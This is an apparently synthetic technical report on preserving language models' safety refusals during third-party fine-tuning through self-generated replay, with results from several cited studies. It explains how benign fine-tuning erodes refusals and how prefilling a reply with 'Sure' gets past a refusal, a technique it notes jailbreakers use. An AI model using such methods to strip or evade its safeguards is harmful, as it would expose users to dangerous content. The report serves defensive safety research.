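# Self-generated and synthetic replay when the original alignment data is unavailable

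## Why fine-tuning needs replay and why the original data is missing

Self-generated replay is a way to fine-tune an aligned language model on a new task without losing the behaviour its developer trained into it. The fine-tuner first has the model write prompts and answers of the kind it already handles well, then trains it on those examples together with the new task. Synthetic replay is the wider class, in which any model may write the prompts or the answers. Both methods substitute for the developer's alignment data, which is usually unavailable. That data consists of the prompts and answers used to train the model to assist users and refuse harmful requests.

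### How fine-tuning erodes refusals

Developers build a chat model in stages. They first pre-train it on a vast body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The pre-trained model can continue a passage, but it does not reliably follow instructions and has no safety training. Next, in alignment training, developers train the model on curated prompts with good answers. They usually follow this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the answers people prefer, or direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. In this report, the original model is the one the developer releases after alignment training, and a third-party fine-tuner is anyone who trains it further without access to the alignment data.

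Most of this further training is supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuner supplies a dataset of prompts x with target answers y, and the optimiser adjusts the model's weights θ to reduce the sum of −log p_θ(y | x) over these examples, where p_θ(y | x) is the probability the model gives to the target answer. If the dataset contains only maths problems, the loss doesn't measure whether the model still refuses to explain how to build a bomb.

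Neural networks tend to lose old skills when fine-tuned on data that doesn't exercise them, because training changes the same weights that carried those skills. This effect is called catastrophic forgetting, and *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (Ding and Wang, 2025) traces research on it back to McCloskey and Cohen in 1989. In language models, it usually appears as a loss of general knowledge and reasoning after narrow training, but models can also stop refusing requests they used to refuse.

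Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed early on, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, that fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model less safe. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat for one pass over Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions and answers. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 grade the replies from 1 to 5. The share of replies with the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. Dolly, another harmless dataset, did somewhat less damage, while higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more.

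Newer models have the same weakness. In *SafeTune* (2026), a Llama-3.2-3B model tuned on 8,000 patient–doctor consultations refused 57.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, down from 87.0% before tuning, while its score on medical questions fell by only two points. *HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) tuned Qwen2-7B and Llama-3-8B on ordinary datasets and measured harmful-response rates of 19% to 31% on held-out test checkpoints. *GR-SAP* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) tracked the decline during training using a harmful score, the percentage of answers that a guard model (a separate safety classifier) labels unsafe. As Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on maths problems, its harmful score on one set of jailbreak prompts rose from 10.50 to 21.48 in the first 3,000 steps, then rose only to 22.88 by step 7,000. All of these models are small by the standards of late 2026.

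It is less clear why training on maths problems affects refusals. One explanation, which Aliev and colleagues take from earlier work, is that refusal depends heavily on the first few tokens of an answer, so a small shift there can turn a refusal into compliance. *SAFE-DRIFT* (Jung, Pandia and colleagues, 2026) offers a geometric explanation. A model's answers to a given set of reference prompts change a lot when its weights move in some directions and barely change when they move in others. If the direction that most improves performance on the new task overlaps with the sensitive directions, training hard on that task will also change those answers.

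The measured damage varies widely, and some of it is error. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on tasks with checkable answers. Harmfulness generally rose in the first epoch or two and then fell back. Only the 1B Llama grew more harmful on average, and both 8B models finished about where they began. Some models tuned on multiple-choice or yes/no questions also began answering safety prompts with a single letter or word, and the guard model labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe.

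Publicly posted fine-tunes also give a mixed picture. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, found that those in the Llama-3.2-1B family scored an average of 4.9 points lower on safety than the developer's instruct version, while the Qwen3-1.7B family showed no average drop. The Llama figure overstates the loss from ordinary fine-tuning, because the sample includes the raw pre-trained model (without it the mean drop is about 3.1 points) and others that their makers left unsafe on purpose. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports that among medical models, Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe lost safety and UltraMedical gained it.

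Training settings probably explain part of the spread. In *DataRx* (2026), higher learning rates generally improved task accuracy but also worsened safety loss, so a fine-tuner who looks only at accuracy may pick the more damaging setting. Fine-tuning on harmless data does not always erode a model's refusals, but we can't assume they survived just because the data was harmless.

### Mixing the old data back in

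The standard remedy is rehearsal, or replay, which means training on examples of the old behaviour alongside the new task so that the loss measures both. Qi and colleagues tried this with a public safety dataset that pairs harmful instructions with safe answers. Adding 250 of these pairs to the Alpaca run cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of worst-grade replies from 31.8% to 21.8%. The rate was 19.7% with 500 pairs and 22.1% with 1,000, so the extra examples had stopped helping while the rate was still well above the original 5.5%. Their explanation is that reinforcement learning had shaped the original refusals, and a few hundred supervised examples may not reproduce its effect.

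Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, used the same safety dataset and found a much larger benefit. They scored harm from 0 to 4 after tuning on 20,000 Alpaca examples. The score was 2.37 with no safety data, 1.48 with 150 random safety examples and 0.57 with 1,000. With too many safety examples, the model began to refuse harmless requests. They name their model only as LLaMA 2 7B, so it is unclear whether the safety examples preserved a chat model's refusals or taught refusals to a model that had none.

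Both experiments used safety data that did not come from the model's developer. Fang and colleagues could test the original alignment data on OLMo 2, because its developer publishes its training data. Averaged over five tasks, OLMo 2's harmful score was 0.95 without replay and 0.60 when the original data made up a tenth of the training mix. The gain was small, but the model had lost little safety without replay. At the same share, two open safety datasets made OLMo 2 less safe. Aegis raised its score to 2.53, and BeaverTails raised it to 14.01. Llama 3 scored 6.28 without replay; Aegis lowered that to 3.62, but BeaverTails raised it to 31.60. A fine-tuner who replays a public safety dataset may well end up with a less safe model than one who uses no replay.

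The same mismatch may affect general ability. Ding and Wang mixed each of eight public instruction datasets separately into medical training for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, and in every case the average score on four benchmarks fell below the original model's. Their comparison has no run on the medical data alone, so it does not show how much of the drop the public data caused and how much was forgetting that the public data failed to prevent.

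### Who publishes alignment data

Most developers of open-weight models publish the weights but not the alignment data. Of the four model families that Fang and colleagues tested (OLMo 2, Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral), only OLMo 2 comes with its training corpus.

The Olmo family, from the Allen Institute for AI, is the clearest exception, and its current generation is just as open. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the data for every stage of training, including Dolci, the post-training collection for supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. Dolci includes safety examples. The breakdown reprinted in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) lists 10,957 fine-tuning examples and 2,203 preference pairs from one safety set, CoCoNot, in a fine-tuning mix of about 2.1 million. In *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026),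 an outside team trained on 233,804 Dolci preference pairs, some of them about safety, to strengthen general assistant behaviour after adapting a model to Wolof. A newer release, *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), changes the architecture, and its developers have not yet examined how that affects safety. Ettinger and colleagues also count Marin, Apertus and LLM360's K2-V2 as fully open.

NVIDIA is a partial exception. With *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), it released weights, recipes and a post-training collection for "agentic, reasoning, and general model capabilities". That description doesn't mention safety, although the model's reinforcement learning included safety environments. Safety data is available separately: NVIDIA's index of open datasets has a row for safety, refusals and content moderation, and a third-party model card, Pongsasit's *nemotron-3-sfted*, lists an NVIDIA dataset called Nemotron-SFT-Safety-v2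 as its training data. It is unclear whether these datasets contain everything that shaped a given Nemotron model's refusals. They may also be similar to synthetic replay, since for *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) NVIDIA sorted safety prompts by the type of response its guidelines called for, generated answers to match, and discarded any that a content-moderation classifier flagged.

Alignment data may also be kept secret for safety. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, an anonymous conference submission, recommends keeping it confidential because someone who can read it can pick fine-tuning examples to match it. In the paper's experiments, refusals broke more easily when the fine-tuning data resembled the alignment data, with attacks succeeding up to 10.33% more often than after alignment on dissimilar data. But confidentiality makes work harder for everyone else. The researchers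 had no access to the data behind Llama-2-7B-Chat, so they had to approximate its guardrails by collecting that model's answers to 7,774 harmful prompts and training a base model on subsets of them.

### Replaying generated examples

Ding and Wang credit Robins (1995) with the idea of rehearsal, re-exposing a network to earlier material while it learns something new. Rehearsal in this form requires stored examples. Shin and colleagues (2017) removed that requirement with generative replay, in which a generative model produces synthetic examples of the earlier tasks. A language model already generates text, so it can produce its own replay data. In 2024, Huang and colleagues did this with self-synthesized rehearsal, which uses earlier checkpoints of the model to write and refine examples for the next stage of training. Fang and colleagues applied the method to safety alignment.

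Anyone who builds a replay set this way has four choices to make. Two of the methods above make them quite differently:

| Choice | Ding and Wang | Fang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the prompts | The original model, given only the marker that opens a user's turn | The original model, asked for prompts on safety topics |
| Who writes the answers | The original model and two others | The original model |
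| How to check the examples | The same three models score every answer and keep the best | Filters remove poor prompts; a guard model finds unsafe answers for revision |
| How they enter the training loss | Joined to the new task's data, as 83% of the total | Mixed in, as 10% of the total by default |

The replay prompts determine which behaviour the training protects. A stronger outside model may write better answers to them, but training on those answers moves the fine-tuned model towards the outside model instead of preserving its original behaviour. Answers from the original model need checking because it sometimes complies with harmful requests, and replaying those answers would train the fine-tuned model to do the same. The loss determines how strongly the replay counteracts training on the new task.

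### KL divergence

To say whether a model has stayed where it was, one needs a measure of distance between models. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) × ln( P(y) / Q(y) )

It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose that the original model refuses a certain prompt with probability 0.9 and complies with probability 0.1, and that after fine-tuning the figures are 0.6 and 0.4. Then

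KL(original ‖ fine-tuned) = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.365 − 0.139 = 0.226

Swapping the models in the formula changes the result to 0.311. Putting the original model first weights each outcome by how often that model would produce it, so the divergence is large when the fine-tuned model no longer gives the original's answers. Putting the fine-tuned model first makes the divergence large when that model gives answers the original almost never gave. Real text has too many possible answers to sum over, so researchers estimate the sum from samples or work token by token.

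Jung and colleagues define unwanted drift as the KL divergence KL(original ‖ fine-tuned), averaged over a set of reference prompts. They show that this drift limits the average rise in the probability of any chosen set of bad outputs to at most √(KL/2). In the example, that limit is about 0.34, and compliance rose by 0.30. The guarantee covers only prompts like the reference ones, so a model with low average drift could still change a lot on a jailbreak unlike any of them.

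KL divergence also explains why a model's own answers are a natural thing to replay. If the fine-tuner samples answers from the original model and trains on them with the ordinary supervised loss, the expected loss on each prompt equals KL(original ‖ fine-tuned) plus the entropy of the original model's answers. In the example, the loss of 0.551 is the sum of 0.325 for the entropy and 0.226 for the divergence. The new weights cannot change the entropy, so training can lower the expected loss on those prompts only by bringing the model back towards the original, including whatever the original got wrong.

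## Where the prompts come from

The ideal replay prompts would be the developer's own. The prompt mismatch is the difference between those and the prompts a fine-tuner uses, and a third-party fine-tuner usually can't measure it. The fine-tuner does have the model, which learned from the developer's prompts and can reproduce some of them, as well as prompts written by other people and other models.

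### Imitating a few examples

Huang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Self-Synthesized Rehearsal*, start from a handful of real examples and have a model write more of the same kind. They designed self-synthesized rehearsal (SSR) for a model that learns several tasks one after another and forgets the earlier ones. Once the model has learned a task, SSR builds a replay set for it in three steps:

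1. The base model, meaning the model as it stood before the first task, reads two examples of the task and continues the pattern with a new prompt and answer. Shuffling the examples and sampling again produces more.
2. The latest model, which has learned every task so far, answers each new prompt, and its answer replaces the base model's.
3. K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, sorts the results into 20 groups of similar examples. SSR keeps those nearest the centre of each group, up to a tenth of the size of the task's original dataset.

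The first step uses the older base model because it depends on in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt without any training. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that fine-tuning on specific tasks badly weakens this ability, and the base model still has it. But the base model never learned the tasks, so its answers are unreliable and the latest model rewrites them. When Huang and colleagues skipped the rewriting, average scores fell and the model forgot much more.

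The main test of self-synthesized rehearsal (SSR) used five tasks from a public benchmark: question answering, question writing, sentiment analysis, summarisation and translation. Each task had 2,000 training examples, and the score measured how much the model's output overlapped with reference answers. Averaged over three task orders, Llama-2-7b-chat finished with 52.58 using SSR, 50.52 when it replayed 10% of the real data, and 32.30 with no replay. Training on all five tasks at once, which avoids forgetting, gave 52.81.

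SSR's invented examples surprisingly beat real ones. To find out why, Huang and colleagues kept the real prompts but replaced the answers with ones from the latest model. This also beat the original pairs, and SSR usually scored between the two methods. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the answers, and the synthetic prompts are roughly as good as real ones but no better.

One SSR experiment comes closer to preserving an assistant's general behaviour. Alpaca-7b is a Llama model tuned on 52,000 everyday instructions. After it learned the five tasks without replay, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on general instructions fell from 21.08% to 8.82%. SSR kept it at 19.68%, using about 520 synthetic examples that the older Llama model generated by imitating about 50 real ones. Replaying a tenth of the real instructions gave 20.06%. SSR did less to preserve general knowledge, as the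 model's score on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, still dropped from 41.0 to 37.1.

The first step is an obstacle for a third-party fine-tuner because it needs examples to imitate. In the five-task test, these came from 1% of the real training data, or about 20 examples per task, but other examples worked about as well. With Llama-2-7b, examples of the same task from outside the training data gave 52.54 and examples with the answers removed gave 52.61, against 52.61 for the standard method in the same task order. So a fine-tuner who wanted safety prompts could probably write a couple of dozen harmful requests by hand and have a pre-trained model extend the list. A pre-trained model should also be more likely than a chat model to write them, because it hasn't been trained to refuse.

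Huang and colleagues tested only ordinary language tasks, so their results don't establish that the method works for safety. They also warn that the synthetic examples may contain unsafe content. Generated requests also tend to resemble the examples they imitate. If the handwritten requests are all about weapons and hacking, the new ones mostly will be too, and replay will do little for the model's handling of self-harm or fraud.

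### Opening the user's turn

A second method needs no examples. A chat model receives a conversation as one continuous text, laid out in a chat template that uses special tokens to mark where each turn begins and who is speaking. Normally the software inserts the marker that opens the user's turn, then the user's message, then the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) gave the model only the first marker. A language model predicts the next token whoever's turn it is, so it writes a plausible user message. Feeding that message back in the normal way produces the answer. Ding and Wang generated their replay prompts this way.

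The method is cheap. Xu and colleagues used it to generate 4 million prompts and answers with the 8B and 70B versions of Llama-3-Instruct. The estimated cost per thousand pairs was $0.12 for the 8B model and $1.10 for the 70B model. If the user marker is repeated after an answer, the model writes a follow-up question, although the 8B model sometimes stopped writing as the user and needed an extra instruction to prevent this.

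Pairs generated this way also seem to be more useful than pairs generated by imitation. Xu and colleagues trained the pre-trained Llama-3-8B on 300,000 pairs that its own chat version had written this way. After an adjustment for answer length, the new model won 22.0% of comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo on a test of general instructions, close to the 22.9% for Meta's official chat model. Training on pairs that the same chat model had written by imitating seed examples gave only 7.2%. The imitation set was a third of the size, but size is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since training on a public synthetic set of 6.47 million conversations gave only 9.1%.

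#### Why an empty turn produces training data

Xu and colleagues suggested that the model had implicitly memorised the kinds of prompts in its alignment data, but left the question open. Barbero, Gu and colleagues tested this in *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) on OLMo 2, whose published training data allows a direct comparison. They hypothesised that the model associates the template's special tokens with post-training data because developers introduce those tokens only in post-training. They sampled a million texts from OLMo 2 13B using only the opening tokens, then searched for each text's closest match among the 939,000 examples in the model's supervised fine-tuning set.

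What counts as a match depends heavily on the measure. String matching counts the edits needed to turn one text into another, and by this measure almost none of the first 100,000 samples were copies. Barbero and colleagues argue that string matching misses examples the model has memorised. For instance, the model reproduced a multiple-choice arithmetic question and its correct answer but changed some of the wrong options. String matching gave the pair a score of 0.70, well under the usual cut-off of 0.9. They preferred to compare embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text's meaning, and the same pair scored 0.99. By their estimate, string matching undercounts memorised examples at least tenfold.

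Barbero and colleagues then checked whether the template itself makes a difference. Over 1,000 samples each, the average similarity to the closest training example was 0.892 with the opening user tokens and 0.857 with only the token that marks the start of a text. The template helps, but both averages are below 0.95, the threshold they chose for memorisation after inspecting pairs. In their examples, a pair scoring 0.90 consists of two car-rental problems with different details, and a pair scoring 0.85 consists of a question about the days left before a professor's deadline and one about how long a professor spends marking. A typical sample therefore belongs to the same genre as something in the training data without being a copy of it, which may be enough for replay.

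It is less obvious why a model should learn to write prompts at all, since supervised fine-tuning usually trains it only on the answers. Xu and colleagues found that their method worked even on models trained like this. Barbero and colleagues offer a tentative explanation. Suppose a training step with learning rate η changes the weights from θ to θ′ in order to make answer A more likely after question Q. To a first approximation, the effect on the question itself is

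log P(Q; θ′) ≈ log P(Q; θ) + η × [∇ log P(A | Q; θ) · ∇ log P(Q; θ)]

Each gradient (∇) is the direction to move the weights to make that text more likely. If the two directions overlap, their product is positive and the question becomes more likely too. Such overlap seems plausible, since many of the weights that help a model answer a question about compound interest would also help it write such a question.

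Models can also reproduce prompts used in reinforcement learning. Barbero and colleagues sampled 100,000 texts from Open-Reasoner-Zero, a maths and reasoning model with public training data, and found some of its training questions word for word. Reinforcement learning rewards good answers and never directly trains the model to produce the questions, yet the probability of some questions had risen from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵. This is encouraging for replay because developers often use reinforcement learning to shape refusals, but nobody has shown that safety prompts can be recovered the same way.

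#### What the template misses

The samples do not cover the training data evenly. When Barbero and colleagues looked for the best match to each training example among the million samples, some examples had near-copies and others had nothing close. The model reproduced examples more often if similar material appeared in earlier training stages, or if the dataset contained many versions of the same problem. Rare and unusual prompts were less likely to appear.

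The consequences show up in training. Barbero and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 7B once on its original data and once on about 930,000 examples obtained from the template, after some filtering by Gemini 2.5:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Original data | Extracted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | Difficult reasoning tasks | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| MMLU | Academic knowledge | 61.2 | 60.5 |
| GSM8K | School maths problems | 73.8 | 78.5 |
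| MATH | Competition maths | 20.8 | 17.1 |
| PopQA | Factual recall | 25.3 | 24.9 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 51.1 | 55.3 |
| DROP | Reading and arithmetic | 59.5 | 59.2 |
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 66.2 | 50.3 |

Most scores are close, and a few are higher. The score for following precise instructions is much lower, and Barbero and colleagues suspect that too few of the extracted examples required that skill. Xu and colleagues had the same problem with maths. The model they trained on the 70B model's prompts scored 47.9 on GSM8K, against 71.7 for Meta's chat model. Adding 150,000 prompts on maths, code and reasoning raised the score to 63.1.

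None of these benchmarks measures refusals, where the gap is probably widest. More than half of the 70B model's prompts were requests for information, followed by creative writing, advice, planning and maths. A guard model flagged less than 1% of the pairs as potentially harmful. If a fine-tuner used 700 of these pairs as replay in a training set of 7,000 examples, fewer than seven would be likely to involve anything harmful. That replay may preserve the model's general manner and helpfulness, but it contains very few examples that could help preserve its refusals.

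To leave the user's turn empty, the fine-tuner must control the exact tokens that the model receives. This is easy with open weights, but companies that offer a model only through an interface normally add the template themselves, so customers who fine-tune these models cannot do this.

### Asking for a request the model refused

The simplest way to get more safety prompts out of the template is to steer the model. Xu and colleagues did this for maths, code and other languages with a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, that described the type of chatbot and what its users would ask. Fang and colleagues decided against this for GR-SAP, their replay method for safety. Two of their four test models, OLMo 2 and Mistral, have no system prompt. Where a model does have one, small changes in its wording can alter how well and how safely the model behaves, so steering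 could change the behaviour the fine-tuner wants to record.

Fang and colleagues steer the model through the user's turn instead. They tell the model that it refused a "specific request" that raised concerns in a named domain, such as terrorism, and ask it to repeat the request and explain the refusal. No such refusal happened, so the model has to invent a request that fits. They also begin the model's reply with "Sure, the specific request is" and an opening quotation mark, and the model continues with a new prompt.

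The phrase "specific request" appears in bold in both turns, which discourages the model from echoing the user's message. The fine-tuner must also remove any token that the software adds automatically at the end of the text, or the model will treat its half-written reply as finished. The prepared opening probably makes the model much less likely to refuse. If refusals depend heavily on the first few tokens of an answer, a reply that begins with "Sure" is already past the point where the model would normally decline. Attackers use the same technique to jailbreak models.

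Fang and colleagues listed 38 domains, including violence, human trafficking, self-harm, copyright, privacy and "non-violent unethical behavior". They sampled 512 prompts for each, which gave 19,456 candidates before filtering. They passed the prompts back to the model as ordinary user messages and collected its answers. The whole process, including later filtering and correction, took about 13 minutes per model on one H100 GPU.

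The published examples are short and direct. Qwen2.5 generated a request for access to a cloud storage system without going through the official login, and Mistral generated one for a passage ridiculing a particular person. Llama 3 generated a request for a vivid murder scene for a crime novel. When Llama 3 then complied with that request, Fang and colleagues treated this as a sign that aligned models can still give harmful answers. That is debatable, since many developers would want their model to help a novelist. Some prompts that a model describes as refused are ones it should answer, and training it to refuse them would push it towards over-refusal.

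The domain list solves the bare template's coverage problem, but only for the topics on the list. It also fixes how much weight each topic gets. Economic crime, financial crime and white-collar crime each get 512 samples, so together they get three times as many as self-harm, regardless of the developer's priorities. And because every prompt is supposed to be one the model refused, the method isn't designed to produce harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. A fine-tuner who also wants to keep the model willing to answer such requests will need prompts from another source.

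### Prompts from other models and public datasets

The prompts can come from a model other than the original. Huang and colleagues tested this by having a different model write the examples for Llama-2-7b, while the latest version of Llama-2-7b still supplied the answers. The average score was 52.71 when the older Llama-7b wrote the examples, against 52.61 for the standard method. With Alpaca-7b it was 52.07, a small drop that they attribute to Alpaca's weaker in-context learning after fine-tuning. Two examples of the task were apparently enough to keep each model's output relevant.

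For safety, the fine-tuner can take prompts from a public dataset, discard the answers and have the original model write new ones. Training a reasoning model to write out long chains of thought before it answers can weaken its refusals, and Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) use this method in *THINKSAFE* to restore them. This is repair rather than replay in the strict sense, because there is no new task, but they build the data in the same way. A frozen copy of the model answers harmful and harmless prompts from SafeChain, a public safety dataset. For the harmful prompts, they add an instruction telling the model that the prompt is harmful and that it should refuse. A guard model removes unsafe answers, and the model then trains on the rest without the added instruction.

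On Qwen3-8B, this cut the share of harmful answers on HarmBench from 35.1% to 9.1%. Average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 76.1% to 78.4%. Lee and colleagues tested only single-turn prompts, on models of up to 8B parameters.

Fang and colleagues made Llama 3 less safe by replaying both the prompts and the answers from BeaverTails, a public dataset. They did not try the prompts with Llama 3's own answers, so their experiment cannot show whether the prompts or the answers did the damage. *ThinkSafe* succeeded with public prompts, which suggests that the answers were the larger problem.

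#### What outside prompts add

One advantage is the supply of harmless prompts, which help keep the model from refusing harmless requests. After *ThinkSafe* training, Qwen3-8B refused 1.2% of the harmless but alarming-sounding requests in XSTest, up from 0.4%. A competing method, which trains on immediate refusals of harmful prompts with a short, fixed piece of reasoning, raised the figure to 37.6%. The two methods differ in more than their prompts, so the comparison only suggests that the harmless prompts helped.

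Public datasets also contain styles of attack that a model is unlikely to produce when asked to write a request it would refuse. These styles matter because models that handle plain requests well can still fail badly on disguised ones. Before any fine-tuning, Fang and colleagues measured a harmful score of 0.86 for Qwen2.5 on the BeaverTails test prompts and 41.54 on WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreak prompts. Llama 3 showed a smaller gap. Replay does not necessarily need to include jailbreaks, since GR-SAP's direct requests also brought Llama 3's score on WildJailbreak below 1 during maths training. But a fine-tuner worried about a particular style of attack can add examples of it from a public dataset, which is hard to do with prompts the model generates itself.

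Filtering can make a broad set of prompts narrow again. Lee and colleagues showed this with a common procedure that samples five answers to each prompt, without any instruction to refuse, and keeps the prompt only if the guard model passes all five. If the model answers a prompt safely with probability α, the prompt is kept with probability α⁵, which is 95% when α is 99%, 59% when α is 90%, and only 3% when α is 50%. The procedure removes most of the prompts on which the model needs practice. When Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the remaining prompts, its combined rate of harmful answers and over-refusals was 21.3%, slightly worse than the 19.6% before training. When the answers were sampled with the instruction to refuse, the rate was 4.5%.

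#### What they lose

Outside prompts are somewhat less similar to the developer's own. Fang and colleagues measured this on OLMo 2 with MAUVE, a score that compares two collections of text and approaches 1 as they become indistinguishable. Compared with OLMo 2's original safety prompts, the prompts in three public safety datasets scored between 0.25 and 0.32, while GR-SAP's scored 0.455, which is higher but still well below 1.

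The comparison depends on which public datasets one picks. OLMo 2's safety data consists of three public collections, CoCoNot, WildGuard and WildJailbreak, so a fine-tuner who chose those would have the developer's exact prompts. Other developers may well have used public prompts too, but outsiders can only guess which ones if the developers don't say.

A fine-tuner may care more about covering the attacks that users will actually send than about matching the developer's training set. But the original model may handle those attacks badly, as Qwen2.5 did on WildJailbreak, in which case its answers would need correcting before replay.

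## Who writes the answers

Replaying a safety prompt requires an answer to train on. The original model can write one, a stronger model may write a better one, or the fine-tuner can keep the answer that came with a public dataset. The choice matters because training pulls the model towards the behaviour of the model or person that wrote the answers. Few experiments change only the source of the answers, so most published comparisons mix its effect with those of other differences.

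### Sampling from a frozen copy

Before training starts, the fine-tuner makes a frozen copy of the original model, whose weights never change, and samples its answer to each safety prompt once. The fine-tuner then adds each prompt and answer to the training data for the new task, and can reuse the answers for later tasks. Training a model on its own outputs, or on those of an earlier copy, is a form of self-distillation.

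Most methods store the answers as plain text. The text records which token the model picked at each position, but not how likely it was to pick a different one. A fine-tuner can also store the probability that the original model gave to every token in its vocabulary, and train the new model to match those. If p₀ is the original model and p_θ is the model in training, the loss at position t of an answer y is

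- with stored text: −log p_θ(y_t | x, y_<t)
- with stored probabilities: Σ_v p₀(v | x, y_<t) × log( p₀(v | x, y_<t) / p_θ(v | x, y_<t) )

where y_<t is the answer so far and v runs over the vocabulary. The formula for stored probabilities is KL(original ‖ fine-tuned) for a single token. Averaged over many answers from the original model, both losses push the weights in the same direction, but the probabilities carry more information per answer. Suppose again that the original model refuses a prompt with probability 0.9, and that the first token settles the matter. One stored answer shows either a refusal or compliance, and it would take many samples to reveal the ratio. The probabilities reveal it at once.

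Text takes far less space to store than a model's output probabilities. Vocabularies can exceed 100,000 tokens, so a 500-token answer comes with more than 50 million probabilities, and it is usually easier to keep the frozen copy of the model in memory and recompute them during training. Matching probabilities directly also requires both models to share a vocabulary, whereas text can come from any model. People can also read, filter and edit text.

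Stored text can also be slightly unrepresentative of the model. Fang and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature of 0.8, which makes likely tokens even more likely. In the example above, that temperature would raise the share of refusals from 90% to about 94%.

### The model's own answers against public datasets

The main experiment on GR-SAP is the largest comparison of replay data for safety. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on five tasks: school maths, competition maths, sentence completion, working out what a pronoun refers to, and medical exam questions. Each training set had 7,168 to 10,240 examples. At the default mixing ratio of r = 0.1, roughly 700 to 1,000 of these were replay examples, replacing task examples. The safety test used prompts from four datasets (BeaverTails, SafeRLHF, WildGuard and WildJailbreak), and a guard model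 labelled the answers.

This table gives the harmful score averaged over the tasks and test sets, with three runs of each experiment:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | No replay | Aegis | BeaverTails | GR-SAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 2.53 | 14.01 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 | 3.73 | 6.28 | 3.62 | 31.60 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5 | 12.39 | 16.41 | 11.78 | 42.21 | 10.70 |
| Mistral | 37.25 | 45.54 | 12.81 | 43.42 | 13.68 |

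GR-SAP made every model safer than fine-tuning without replay did. Aegis came close to GR-SAP on Qwen2.5 and did slightly better on Mistral. GR-SAP usually lowered accuracy on the new task by less than a point. The main exception was Mistral, whose accuracy on the pronoun task fell from 82.35% to 73.09%, although that result varied a lot between runs.

All four models also ended up safer than they were before fine-tuning, and Mistral's score fell from 37.25 to 13.68. Replaying a faithful sample of Mistral's answers should have returned the score to near 37. The difference probably comes from replacing unsafe answers. When the guard model flagged an answer, Fang and colleagues told the model that the request was harmful, had it write a refusal, and trained on the refusal instead.

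The GR-SAP column therefore measures the combined effect of the model's own answers and the corrections. Without any filtering or correction, Llama 3's own answers gave a harmful score of 5.91, barely better than no replay and worse than Aegis. The columns also use different prompts. The table is good evidence for the whole method, but it doesn't show that a model's own answers are better than answers from another source.

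### Why "safe" answers made models less safe

The BeaverTails result is strange because Fang and colleagues had removed every example labelled unsafe. They attributed the result to noisy, low-quality data but did not test this. The dataset's history suggests a more specific explanation.

BeaverTails contains 333,963 question-answer pairs, which crowdworkers labelled safe or unsafe. According to *Representation Noising* (2024), the makers of BeaverTails used Alpaca-7b to produce harmful answers. Alpaca-7b was trained on everyday instructions, so it was unlikely to refuse. The *Representation Noising* experiments required a refusal for each harmful question, so the researchers generated them with Llama-2-7b-chat.

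The "safe" label also covers more than refusals. *CourtGuard* (2026) explains that it applies to the question and answer together, so a pair with a harmful question can still count as safe if the answer removes the risk, either by refusing or by going along with the request in a harmless way. For example, someone might ask how to get back at a neighbour and be advised to have a frank conversation. That answer is harmless, but it trains the model to start helping where it might have declined. If refusals depend heavily on the first few tokens, many such examples could seriously weaken the model's tendency to refuse.

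Some of the labels are also doubtful. The annotators agreed on them only 81.68% of the time, and *CourtGuard* describes answers labeled safe that begin with a disclaimer and then give the instructions anyway.

Pham and colleagues provide some direct evidence that refusals matter. They sorted safety examples into four types by whether the request was harmful and whether the answer refused it. They added 50 examples of one type at a time to ordinary instruction data. Refusals of harmful requests protected the model best. A version of BeaverTails with only these refusals also worked better than the full dataset.

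The GR-SAP scores fit this explanation. BeaverTails made the three safer models much worse and left Mistral, which already complied with many harmful requests, about where it was without replay. Data that teaches a general habit of answering would likely have this effect. Training the same models on the refusals alone would test the explanation. Until someone does that, a fine-tuner using a public dataset should check how often its answers refuse rather than rely on the safety label.

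### Picking the best answer from several models

In contrast, Ding and Wang, who were trying to preserve general ability, used the original model's prompts but selected answers from several models. Llama-3-70B-Instruct wrote 100,000 prompts, and then it, GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct each wrote three answers to every prompt. The same three models scored all nine answers from 1 to 5 on criteria such as helpfulness, relevance and clarity, and the answer with the highest average went into the replay set.

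They mixed this set with medical questions and answers, fine-tuned Llama-3-70B-Instruct on the result, and tested it on general knowledge, graduate-level science, instruction following and hard maths:

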